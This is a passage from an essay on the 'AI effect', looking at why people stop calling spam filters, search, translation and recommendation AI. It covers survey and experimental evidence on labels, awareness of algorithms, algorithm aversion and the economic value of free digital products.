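The standard example of the AI effect contains at least three objections, and only the commentators' objection, that a known method cannot be intelligent, fits the theory. McCarthy and McDermott applied standards they could have stated before the match. Researchers also disagreed about whether to call Deep Blue AI. *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), published by AAAI, the field's American professional association, lists workshop papers that include one called "Does Deep Blue use AI?"

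### Success under another name

Some work stopped being called AI because it became part of another field. O'Toole gives the example of symbolic mathematics, in which a program factorises a polynomial or finds an integral by manipulating symbols, as a student would. This was an early goal of AI, and researchers made such good progress that it became part of the study of algorithms. According to Packt's *Always one step ahead*, A* (pronounced "A star"), a method for finding the shortest path through a network, was a new AI technique in the 1960s and is now an ordinary algorithm that game programmers use to move characters. Finding a route on a road map is the same kind of problem. A pollster who counts navigation apps as AI is therefore partly counting a type of software that many programmers stopped calling AI long ago.

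Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, also observed that successful ideas in AI tended to grow into separate disciplines. Speech recognition is a common example, though the separation was never complete. McDermott still counted it among AI's achievements in 1997, and American Heritage described speech recognition and fraud detection as "sometimes called artificial intelligence". The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that until recently people would have called neural networks machine learning, deep learning or big data. When Peter Norvig's account of Google's learned ranking model came out in 2008, a data-mining newsletter relayed it.

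These name changes matter to the public mainly because companies also stopped selling the products as AI, a label they had good reason to avoid for a long time.

### A name that researchers avoided

Funding for AI has collapsed more than once. Bender describes cuts in the United States after a critical report in 1966 and in Britain after another in 1973. She writes that during these "AI winters" people kept working on practical problems such as speech and text processing, often without calling it AI. A longer winter followed the brief boom in expert systems in the 1980s and, by Haigh's account, lasted through the 1990s and into the early 2000s. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who wrote that many machine learning experts would be irritated to have "AI" attached to their work because they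 associated it with a long list of failed ideas.

McCarthy tells a story from the 1970s about how a funder's embarrassment can affect what researchers say. He explained to a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, how a student's chess program contributed to pattern recognition in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student "kindly not acknowledge our support" in his dissertation. The manager was embarrassed about chess, not the term AI, but the incentive was similar.

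The evidence that companies avoided the word "AI" is mostly recollections like these, and nobody seems to have counted how many companies dropped it. But the dates fit, since the early work on recommendation and statistical translation, the Google prototype, and Google's use of machine learning to correct spelling in searches all date from between 1992 and 2001, during the long AI winter, when "AI" was a poor selling point. Many people must have seen Google correct their spelling without anyone telling them that it had to do with AI.

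### What experiments show about pride and about words

In a 2023 paper called *The AI Effect*, the psychologists Santoro and Monin, who worked together at Stanford, tested Tesler's idea that people protect their sense of being special. They first sorted human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those that people think it lacks, such as humour, personality and beliefs. In the main test, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human.

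In four experiments with nearly 5,000 people in all, those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that AI seems to lack. The psychologists' summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

Readers raised their opinion of humour and personality, but they left logic where it was and did not lower their opinion of language. Tesler would presumably have expected both logic and language to fall, since on his view people deny that whatever a machine does is intelligence. The experiments also measured ideas about humans rather than software, so they don't show that anyone would stop calling a translation program AI. Santoro and Monin ran them before ChatGPT, and they wonder whether people who now use such tools every day would react the same way.

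*AI-induced dehumanization* is the nearest later work, though it is not a replication and some of its results point in another direction. In its experiments, people saw a humanlike mind in machines with social and emotional skills, which led them to see actual people as somewhat less human. The effect reversed when the machine had abilities that no human could have. How people redraw the line between humans and machines seems to depend on the kind of machine they have in mind.

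*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) describes another set of experiments, which tested the effect of the word "AI" itself. Participants were English speakers recruited online, about three-quarters of them British. In the first study, 397 people each rated one of ten terms on several scales from 1 to 5. In the second, 622 people read about a work decision that either assigned a factory worker to check a machine or evaluated a call-centre worker from recordings of his calls. The decision-maker was a human manager or a system under one of six names, and nothing else in the story changed. People rated fairness from 1 to 7.

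| Term | Familiar (1–5) | Humanlike (1–5) | Fair when evaluating a worker (1–7) | Fair when assigning work (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.98 | 2.39 | 3.00 | 5.62 |
| Computer program | 3.80 | 1.76 | 3.15 | 5.91 |
| Robot | 2.54 | 1.90 | 3.38 | 5.67 |
| Automated system | 3.46 | 1.82 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Algorithm | 3.26 | 1.97 | 3.74 | 5.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.29 | 1.93 | 4.05 | 5.56 |

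(The first two columns of ratings come from the first study and the other two from the second.)

People rated a call-centre evaluation by "artificial intelligence" about one point less fair than the same evaluation by a "sophisticated statistical model". That is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a large effect for a change of name. But each group had only about 40 people, so the real difference could be anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 1.7 points. In the factory story, people rated the statistical model least fair.

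Many people would call a spam filter a "computer program", so for the older applications the more useful comparison is between that term and "artificial intelligence". Their scores differed by only 0.15 points for the evaluation and 0.29 for the assignment, and neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The system's task mattered far more, with "artificial intelligence" scoring 2.6 points higher for assigning a machine check than for judging a person's work.

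The names also made no significant difference when people in the first study judged whether a system or a human would be better at thirteen tasks, including shopping recommendations. Langer and colleagues warn that the comparison with a human may have hidden some differences, because people may group all the terms together as "not a human". Still, these results give no sign that people would think a recommender system better at its job if it were called AI.

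The choice of term did change what people pictured, and it accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed. "Artificial intelligence" seemed more humanlike than any of the other nine terms, even "robot", though its score was fairly low. It scored in the middle of the familiarity scale, which included whether people encounter the thing in everyday life, and well below "computer program". A term that suggests something slightly humanlike and not especially ordinary is a poor fit for a spam filter, regardless of how the filter was developed.

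### Why voice assistants kept the label

Virtual assistants have kept the AI label even though people are used to them, which is evidence against the idea that familiarity removes it. Siri had been on iPhones for seven years by 2018, when most Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's survey recognised virtual assistants and smart speakers as AI but fewer than half recognised Google Translate. Google Translate is older than Siri, so the 2018 result could have meant that Siri just needed more time to lose the label. But Gallup found in late 2024 that most people still knew that assistants use AI.

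Loss of mystery does not explain the pattern either. Hardly anyone who uses a translation app knows how it works, so few people can have stopped calling it AI because they learned how it works. If the theory were right, people who know more about the methods would also call such applications AI less often. People with more education probably know more about the methods, but they did better on Pew's quiz, which means they called spam filters and playlists AI more often.

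Whether a program can converse seems to strongly affect whether the public sees it as intelligent. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that ran on a few simple rules, such as swapping "I" for "you" and turning statements into questions. According to Bender, Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing, and was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Wooldridge says that chatbots that use canned scripts "are not AI". The public and the specialists were therefore using almost opposite tests. People could think a chatbot was intelligent because it talked, even if it had learned nothing, and still mistake a program that had learned to translate from millions of sentences for a dictionary.

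The ability to talk cannot fully explain what people call AI, because most people surveyed in 2018 also counted driverless cars and autonomous drones as AI. These visibly act in the world without anyone steering them. A translation app neither talks nor acts on its own, or at least not in a way that people notice.

### Perhaps nobody took the label away

These patterns fit a simpler account, in which the public's idea of AI has always been a machine that talks or moves like a person. On this view, people never called spam filters AI in the first place. Haigh writes that the public kept equating success in AI with machines that could pass for human, even after textbooks had stopped mentioning that goal. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) observed that computers like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* were nowhere to be seen, while AI research had quietly produced useful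 and widespread technology. The same year, Brooks complained about the "stupid myth" that AI had failed when it was "around you every second of the day," a remark quoted in Wikipedia's *AI winter*.

Even specialists had little reason to call some of the older applications AI. The automatic transcription work that Bender lists dates from 1952, before McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence". She also points out that much research on language processing was neither sold as AI nor inspired by it.

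The case that people really stopped calling something AI once it worked is stronger for chess, which many people did treat as a test of machine intelligence until a machine passed it. Even for chess, American Heritage's claim about "most people" is an impression rather than a poll result. There is no good evidence that the public ever thought of translation, recommendation and spam filtering as AI and then changed its mind. Settling the question would take a survey that asked the public about the same products every year, starting when they were new.

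Chatbots offer a chance to test the AI effect properly, because almost everyone now calls them AI. If fewer people do so as chatbots become ordinary, that would show the effect as it happens. There is no sign of it so far. In Pew's February 2026 survey, chatbots were what people most often thought of first when they heard the term "AI".

### The label comes back

In the past decade companies have attached the old name "artificial intelligence" to new technology, the reverse of what they did in the 1990s. Haigh finds this unusual because the computer industry normally invents new names to make old ideas sound exciting. In his view, companies chose the term because "machine learning" sounds technical, while everyone has seen artificial intelligence in films. Artzi stresses in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* that the term came to researchers from outside, through funding programmes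 and publicity, and that they did not adopt it willingly.

Some of the relabelling went well beyond machine learning. Developers joke that companies call a product AI until they have to build it, and then, in the version Tech Monitor quotes, "it's linear regression." Langer and colleagues cite a 2019 article in The Verge whose headline says that 40% of Europe's "AI startups" do not use AI, though the headline doesn't show how many of those companies had called themselves AI startups. Regulators have since begun to punish false claims. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had made false statements about their use of AI and agreed to pay a total of $400,000.

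Someone who sees "AI" on every app and appliance may learn that her email program uses it, or may decide that the word means nothing. In ordinary conversation, the term's meaning has narrowed. Haigh says that when somebody at his university mentions artificial intelligence, they almost certainly mean generative AI.

### The argument for dropping the word

Some people who value the older applications want to stop calling them AI. In *Machine Learning Has an AI Problem*, Wladawsky-Berger relays this argument from Eric Siegel, who writes about machine learning for business. Most commercial projects predict something specific, such as which card payments are fraudulent or which customers are about to cancel. Siegel's advice is to "call them ML, not AI", because "AI" suggests human-level abilities that these projects neither have nor need. He thinks the overselling contributes to their high failure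 rate, but Wladawsky-Berger's account doesn't compare projects sold under the two names. Siegel also worries that when the hype fades, people may abandon useful machine learning along with the myths.

Bender objects more broadly that putting unrelated technologies under one name lets salespeople use the impressiveness of chatbots to sell products that have little in common with them. She wants people to say which technology they mean. The writer Ted Chiang, whom Haigh quotes in *Between the Booms*, would have preferred the term "applied statistics".

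"Machine learning" has a similar problem, since "learning" is also something that people do. Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school, announced in 2022 that she would stop using both terms. McDermott had warned researchers about such wishful names in 1976. His example, which Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* quotes, was a programmer who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumes what he ought to prove. Switching to "machine learning" would not make the products sound more ordinary either. In Langer and colleagues' first study, the term scored 2.79 for familiarity, slightly below "artificial intelligence".

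Under Siegel's proposal, fraud detection and spam filtering would count as machine learning and not AI, so a person who left them out when a pollster asked whether AI does more good or more harm would be answering correctly. People who want the public to credit AI for its older successes therefore have to argue for keeping the term's broad meaning, even though much of the industry used to avoid the term.

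## Why people seldom notice or credit software that works in the background

A person can accept that her spam filter is AI and still give it no credit, because she rarely has a reason to think about it. This differs from the AI effect, which concerns whether people call the software AI. She may not notice the benefit, or she may attribute it to something else, such as her own good memory.

### Tools that drop out of attention

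In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, a 1991 essay from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Weiser wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear." He attributed this to psychology. Once people have learned something well enough, they stop being aware of it, so someone who glances at a street sign takes in the name without noticing that she is reading. Electric motors disappeared in a similar way. Around 1900 a typical factory had one engine, which drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys. By 1991 an ordinary car contained 22 motors. A careful driver might be able to tell when each one started, but Weiser saw no point in doing so.

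Weiser wanted people to stop noticing their tools, because people who don't have to think about a tool can think about what they are doing with it. On this view, people are right to ignore a spam filter. This is a problem only when a pollster asks them what AI is good for and they don't think of the filter.

Sociological research on infrastructure helps explain when people do notice it. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) studied a computer system built for about 1,400 biologists. They list several features of infrastructure, including that it supports a task without having to be set up again each time, and that people see it when it breaks, such as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out. They also argue that nothing is infrastructure for everybody. The water supply is infrastructure for a cook making dinner, but not for the plumber who works on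 the pipes. Similarly, most people who receive email don't notice the spam filter, but a charity does if its newsletters keep landing in the spam folder.

Infrastructure can also be easy to see. *Internet-human infrastructures* (2020) describes StreetNet, a computer network that thousands of volunteers in Havana run, with cables strung from house to house in view of the street. Gmail's users, by contrast, never see the machines that filter their mail. They help train the filter when they click "Report spam", but probably few think of it as training.

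None of these works measured whether people give less credit to tools they don't notice. A driver who never thinks about her starter motor might still readily agree, if asked, that electric motors are useful.

### What the user of a spam filter gets to see

Spam filters show why the benefit is easy to miss. Google (2015) reported that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox, and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. Google's more recent *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware. These are the company's own figures, and neither page explains how Google measured them, but they are adequate for an illustration. Suppose a woman receives 10,000 wanted messages in a year, spammers send her another 10,000, and the filter only just meets Google's figures.

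| What the filter does | Messages in a year | What she sees |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers wanted mail | 9,995 | The message, with no sign of the filter |
| Stops spam | 9,990 | Usually nothing |
| Lets spam through | 10 | An annoying message |
| Misfiles wanted mail | 5 | Nothing, unless she looks in the spam folder |

The filter makes 19,985 correct decisions and 15 mistakes, but nearly every time she thinks about it, it has just made a mistake. If she judged it only by the times she noticed it, she would think it was terrible.

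How much credit she owes machine learning depends, as with Marta's letter, on what she would have had without it. If she needs three seconds to delete an unwanted message, stopping 9,990 of them saves her just over eight hours a year. But without machine learning she would still have had some filter. If hand-written rules had stopped 90% of the spam, 1,000 messages would have reached her instead of 10, and the learned filter would be saving her about 50 minutes a year. No one could tell from her inbox which estimate is closer to the truth.

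Gmail illustrated Star and Ruhleder's claim about breakdowns on January 24, 2026, when its spam checking partly failed for almost five hours. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a brief error in one component set off so many automatic retries that they overloaded the spam-checking systems. Affected messages arrived with a banner warning that Gmail had not scanned them for spam or harmful software. The Independent's *Google confirms Gmail filtering issue as users are flooded with warning emails* (2026) reported that promotional mail that normally goes to a separate folder appeared in inboxes, and that users complained their mailbox wasn't working properly.

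For a few hours, people could see what the filter normally did for them, but they seem to have experienced this mainly as a fault in their email rather than a reason to appreciate the filter. The banner did not mention AI, so even grateful users had no particular reason to think better of AI.

People can fail to notice when software harms them. In November 2026 a mistake in Microsoft's spam enforcement rules caused its mail servers to reject some legitimate messages to Outlook and Hotmail addresses. Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* points out that recipients could not find these messages, because the servers had sent them back instead of putting them in the spam folder. Only the senders could learn of the error, from a bounce notice. Microsoft blamed its rules, so machine learning may not have been involved. Still, the case shows that people can overlook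 a filter's harm as well as its benefit, and someone who has never noticed a problem may be giving the filter too much credit.

### Who chose what is in the feed

Kelley and colleagues warn that surveys about AI are hard to interpret partly because many people don't realise that common products select things for them. The best-known evidence concerns Facebook. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each participant whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their news feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that an algorithm left some posts out.

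Forty people are too few for a national estimate, and they weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share could have been anywhere from just under half to about three-quarters. The more useful finding is that the 25 blamed the gaps on themselves or their friends, when software had chosen which posts to show. They thought they had missed posts by scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. Several assumed that friends whose posts never appeared had stopped posting, and a few thought those friends had left Facebook. One participant had concluded that she and a friend were not very close.

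Eslami and colleagues then showed participants everything their friends had posted, next to the selection that Facebook had made. Participants were often angry at first. But many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings or exchanges between other people, and by the end 21 of the 40 participants appreciated the filtering. When they could move posts between "shown" and "hidden", participants moved only 17% on average. They were much less happy with Facebook's choice of people, and moved 43% of the friends they saw into a different category.

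The comparison showed participants what they would have got without the algorithm, which users of background software almost never see. About half gave the algorithm some credit afterwards. However, the experiment had no control group, and participants had spent one to three hours with the researchers, so some may have given credit out of politeness. Two to six months later, 24 of the 30 people who answered an email said they were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One had given up Facebook because she felt lied to.

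Participants who knew about Facebook's filtering algorithm had used the site more actively than those who didn't. Everyone who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filtering, probably because Facebook shows managers how many people each post has reached. Participants who knew about the algorithm had not been members for noticeably longer than the others, though a sample of 40 could easily miss a modest difference.

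A larger survey in Norway found that ignorance was common there too, and that it was shrinking. Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021), in *Kjennskap til algoritmer*, asked a web panel how much people knew about the use of algorithms to present recommendations, advertisements and content online. The results, weighted to match the population, were as follows:

| Knowledge of algorithms | 2016 (1,558 people) | 2018 (1,624 people) |
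|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 40.6% |
| Low | 12.8% | 20.8% |
| Some | 20.4% | 26.2% |
| High | 6.4% | 9.8% |
| Very high | 2.2% | 2.6% |

A fall of nearly 18 points in two years is far too large to be sampling error. Gran and colleagues cannot explain it from their data, but they suspect it came from publicity about the European Union's new privacy law and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, both in the spring of 2018. That year, 60% of people aged 50 or over reported no knowledge, compared with 27% of those under 30.

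These figures are people's ratings of their own knowledge, which some may have overstated. Others may know that Spotify picks songs for them but not know the word "algorithm". The figures are also old. Since 2023, European law has required the largest platforms to explain how their recommender systems work and to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, so awareness has probably grown.

Being more aware of algorithms doesn't necessarily lead people to give them more credit. *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (Grant, 2021), an English summary of the Norwegian group's earlier article, reports that people who knew more about algorithms had stronger opinions of automated recommendations, both positive and negative. Those who knew little tended to be neutral or to answer "I don't know". One of the six groups the researchers identified was well informed and hostile, and its members were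 young, well educated and mostly male.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, held online focus groups in March 2022 with 41 people from across the United Kingdom. According to CDEI's *AI Governance* (2022), participants found it hard to name AI in their daily lives unprompted. When moderators showed them examples, including voice assistants, social media feeds and self-driving cars, and asked how they thought these worked, most talked about "cookies", "tagging" or "algorithms" and did not mention AI. They knew some kind of technology was at work, like the Americans who would call a product automated but not AI.

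Targeted advertising came to mind most easily, and many participants found it unsettling. Advertisements are a part of background software that people do see, because an ad for the same pair of shoes on site after site is hard to overlook. All the participants had at least some sense that their devices were listening to their conversations, and they took well-timed advertisements as proof. So people do notice some of this software, but perhaps the intrusive uses first.

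Participants also named benefits when prompted. Older participants mentioned software that had suggested local groups to join during the pandemic, and one person praised Google Maps for being quicker than a paper map. By the end of the three weeks, most agreed that AI's future benefits outweighed its risks, although the risks still came to mind more readily. CDEI's study had no comparison group that skipped the discussions, and its 41 participants were too few to represent a country. Even so, people could evidently recall the benefits with help, and needing that help is a less serious problem than not believing in the benefits.

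### Taking credit for what a search engine found

Search is different from spam filtering because people know they are using it. But they may later remember an answer they looked up as something they already knew.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, report nine experiments on whether searching the internet raises people's ratings of their own knowledge. In the basic version, half the participants looked up answers to questions such as how a zip works, and the other half answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects, such as history or the weather, without outside help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although they had looked up nothing about those subjects. The difference remained when the other group read the same information without searching for it.

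The experiments are weaker evidence about credit than they first appear, because people also felt more knowledgeable when their search turned up nothing useful and they had no benefit to claim. Searching seems to make people feel more knowledgeable in general, which is not the same as taking credit for a particular answer.

*People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. Participants answered general-knowledge questions either alone or with Google. Those who had used Google rated their memory more highly and predicted higher scores on a second quiz that they would take without it. In another experiment, participants looked up answers with either Google or Wikipedia, and later had to say which answers they had found online and which they had known. Google users more often claimed to have known an answer that they had looked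 up.

Speed appears to be part of the reason. When Ward slowed down Google's results, the inflated confidence largely disappeared, perhaps because the wait reminded people that they hadn't known the answer. Wikipedia is also a little slower, since readers have to find the right line in an article. This fits Weiser's idea, because people noticed the tool less when it worked more smoothly.

Other researchers have had mixed results with experiments of this kind. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding Why Searching the Internet Inflates Confidence in Explanatory Ability*, reproduced the main finding of Fisher and colleagues. In an older and more famous study, *Google Effects on Memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported that hard questions made people think of computers, which they inferred from slower reactions to computer-related words. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated that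 experiment as part of a large replication project and did not find the effect. Ferguson, McLean and Risko (2015), in *Answers at Your Fingertips*, found something close to the opposite of overconfidence: people with internet access volunteered fewer answers and felt less sure that they knew them.

The results may be compatible. Having Google available could make people more modest before they search, and having used it could make them more confident afterwards. But all these experiments measured what people thought of themselves, not what they thought of Google, so they don't show whether people who overrate their own memory are any less grateful to the search engine.

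### After a visible mistake

If users of background software mostly notice its errors, it matters how strongly they react to them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could earn money from accurate forecasts. One task was to predict how well business students had done from the information in their applications. Some participants first saw a series of forecasts by a statistical model and how each turned out. Others made forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would decide their bonus.

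In the first study, about two-thirds of the people who had not seen the model make forecasts chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Many people rejected the model even after watching it beat their own forecasts. They forgave human mistakes more easily, even though those mistakes were bigger.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, seem to contradict this. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

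weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The first experiment measured how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice they received, as a fraction of the gap between the two. For example, someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 70 kg, receives advice of 80 kg, and changes her answer to 74.5 kg has moved 0.45 of the way. The average was 0.45 for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 for people who thought the same number came from other people. The preference for the algorithm's advice was weaker when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, and experts in national security gave its advice less weight than laypeople did.

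The two papers' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never learned whether the algorithm had been right, and most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also chose the model if they had not seen it make mistakes. People seem to start with some confidence in algorithms and lose it quickly when they see one make mistakes.

It is less clear that this happens with everyday software. Navigation and translation apps make visible mistakes, yet hundreds of millions of people keep using them. This may be partly because people in the laboratory had to rely on the algorithm entirely or not at all, whereas a driver can ignore a bad turn and follow the rest of the route. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they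 could adjust its forecasts even slightly. The British focus groups also trusted AI more in uses they knew well, which suggests that seeing errors doesn't always put people off permanently. People might also keep a spam filter whatever they thought of it, because the alternative is to sort thousands of messages by hand.

### Getting used to a good thing

Familiarity could also reduce credit by dulling the pleasure that a product once gave. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. In the classic study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 other people. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the others at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in ordinary things such as talking with a friend. But the researchers interviewed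 each person only once, so they could not observe whether anyone's pleasure faded over time.

*The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2018) provides much better evidence. A charity gave simple new houses to randomly chosen poor families in Latin American slums. These families became considerably more satisfied with their lives, but after about eight months 60% of the gain had gone. The houses presumably kept out the rain as well as before, so satisfaction can fade while the benefit remains.

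Applying these findings about houses and lottery prizes to translation apps or search engines is extrapolation. As with the AI effect, a proper test would have had to begin when the products were new. The nearest measurement for a digital product suggests the opposite. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks. Afterwards, these users valued Facebook less than people who had kept using it, whereas they should have valued it more if habit had been hiding its value.

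Facebook is a poor stand-in for a translation app because some Facebook use may be a habit that people are glad to lose. A person who no longer feels delight when her phone translates a menu may still know how useful the translation is. When researchers ask people how much they would need to be paid to go without search engines for a year, the answers are usually large.

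## What search, translation and recommendation have been worth

*Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) gives the best-known estimate: in 2017, Americans wanted a median of $17,530 to go without any search engine for a year. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, people would be getting a great deal from search. Most studies that put a value on such products do not estimate how much of the benefit comes from machine learning.

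### Why free products hardly register in GDP

Economists usually measure the benefit of a product by its consumer surplus. *How much is social media worth?*, a 2018 study in which researchers paid people to stop using Facebook, defines this as the most a person would pay for a service minus the price she pays. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up market prices instead. Suppose a driver would pay $30 for a road atlas and buys one for $10. The sale adds $10 to GDP and gives her a surplus of $20. The next year she uses a free map app that she finds exactly as useful. Her surplus rises to $30, while GDP loses the $10 sale. GDP counts the app's advertising revenue only through the prices of the advertised goods, and what advertisers spend has little to do with what the app is worth to her.

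Because these products have no price, researchers have to ask people either how much they would pay to keep a product or the smallest sum they would take to give it up, which economists call willingness to accept. Willingness to accept suits products that people already have for free. It also tends to be higher than willingness to pay, because people's incomes limit what they can pay but not what they can demand.

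### The price of a year without search

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers asked each person in an online survey to choose between keeping search engines and giving them all up for a year in return for a stated sum. They chose the sum at random. They then fitted a curve to the share of people who kept search at each sum and used it to estimate the median price, at which half would take the money. If 70% of the people offered $5,000 kept search, for example, and 40% of those offered $30,000 did, the median would lie between those sums. Because each person only accepts or refuses one offer, people don't have to think up a figure and have no reason to haggle.

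The median for search was far higher than for other products. It was $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps, as Church reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management. The products that rely most on recommender systems had much lower medians, at $1,173 for online video, $322 for social media and $168 for music. Those three add up to less than a tenth of the figure for search.

The $17,530 figure is hard to take literally. Median personal income in the United States was then about $32,000, so the typical respondent was asking for more than half a year's income, and the choice was hypothetical. For Facebook, the researchers made the choice real for a few randomly chosen participants, who had to stay off the site for a month to get their money. The median in 2017 was $37.76 for the month. Twelve times that is $453, which is more than the hypothetical $322 for a year without any social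 media. Hypothetical choices therefore don't always produce higher answers, though the Facebook experiment included only Facebook users, and the price for a year may not be twelve times the price for a month.

The question's wording probably matters more. A person who loses access to search engines while her colleagues keep theirs might well lose her job too. If everyone lost search, employers would adjust and printed directories would return. The question is also about losing every search engine at once, and people seem much less attached to any particular one. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, paid Google users to try Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted preferred to keep using it afterwards.

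*The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, gives a more conservative estimate, based on a survey with real incentives. It covered nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries and asked about ten popular digital products, which people mostly get for free. The estimated combined benefit was over $2.5 trillion a year, or roughly 6% of those countries' GDP. The 2017 figure for search can't be assumed to still hold, because someone who lost their search engine today could ask a chatbot many of the same questions.

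### Fifteen minutes saved, and who saved them

Measuring the time that search saves gives a less dramatic estimate of its worth than surveys do. In *A day without a search engine*, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2014) had participants look for answers to a random sample of queries from a major search engine and to reference questions sent to the Internet Public Library, either on the web or offline in a university library. Everyone searching the web found an answer, compared with 87% to 90% of those searching offline. For questions answered both ways, the search-engine queries took 7 minutes on the web and 22 in the library, and the reference questions took 9 and 19.

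At $30 an hour, 15 minutes are worth $7.50. For the time saved to be worth $17,530 a year, a person would need to ask about 2,340 questions that she would otherwise have taken to the library, or more than six a day. If each question would also have required an hour's travel, about 470 would be enough. Many people do search more than six times a day, but often for things nobody would spend 22 minutes in a library to find, such as a shop's opening hours or the address of a website. The time saved therefore probably accounts for only part of what people said they would demand.

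None of this separates the search engine from the machine learning inside it. As with the spam filter, what machine learning adds is a difference:

value added by machine learning = value of the product with it − value of the best version without it

Suppose a question takes 22 minutes to answer in a library, 7 minutes with a search engine that ranks pages by a hand-made formula, and 6 minutes with one that has learned to rank them. A woman who asks 100 such questions a year saves 1,600 minutes, or nearly 27 hours, by using the learned search engine instead of the library. She would have saved 1,500 of those minutes with the hand-made formula, so machine learning accounts for only the other 100. If she credits AI with all 27 hours, she credits it with sixteen times what it contributed.

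The 6-minute figure is invented, but the 7-minute figure is close to a real case of search with little machine learning. Chen and colleagues had written up a first version of their experiment by November 2010, when Google still used its hand-made formula. Most of the 15 minutes saved therefore came from crawling the web, indexing it, counting links, and the work of everyone who had put the answers online. Google was using RankBrain by 2017, but the payments people demanded that year are also for search as a whole. Neither study measures the marginal value, and no public study seems to.

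The limited indirect evidence suggests that machine learning added modest value in the early years, when Google's learned ranking model did about as well as the formula, and perhaps more since BERT. Comparing Google with the "best version without it" is complicated, though, because spammers keep changing their pages to exploit whatever formula a search engine uses. Without any machine learning, Google might have got steadily worse. In that case, machine learning has contributed a lot by keeping the results good, but nobody would see the difference. Web search has almost certainly been a success, and plausibly a success for AI, but nobody has measured how much of it is due to AI.

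### Translation on eBay

There is a better study of translation. In 2014 eBay switched from translating its listings with Bing Translator to using its own machine learning system. MIT's *When machine learning packs an economic punch* reports that the new system started with English and Spanish, to encourage trade between the United States and Latin America, and was clearly better by several objective measures.

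Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, used eBay's change of translation system as an experiment. American exports on eBay could have grown that year for many reasons, so they compared exports to Latin America, where the translation had changed, with exports to countries where it had not. They attributed the difference in growth to the new system. This method works as long as exports to both groups of countries would otherwise have grown at the same rate. They estimate that the change raised exports by 10.9%.

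Translation is a believable cause of the increase, which was larger for listings with more words in the title, for inexperienced buyers, and for cheaper items, where the effort of working out a foreign description matters more. A general boom in Latin American shopping would not obviously have caused a larger increase for listings with longer titles.

The 10.9% is the marginal value of replacing one machine-learned system with a better one, since Bing Translator had also learned from data. The gain over the best program with hand-written rules, or over no translation at all, could be much bigger. But an increase in exports isn't an increase in welfare of the same size. A woman in Mexico City who buys a phone case from Ohio instead of from a local shop gains only the difference in value between the two. *How much is social media worth?* cites an older estimate that the median surplus on an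 eBay purchase in 2003 was $4. Purchases made only because the description is a little clearer are probably worth less than that to the buyer.

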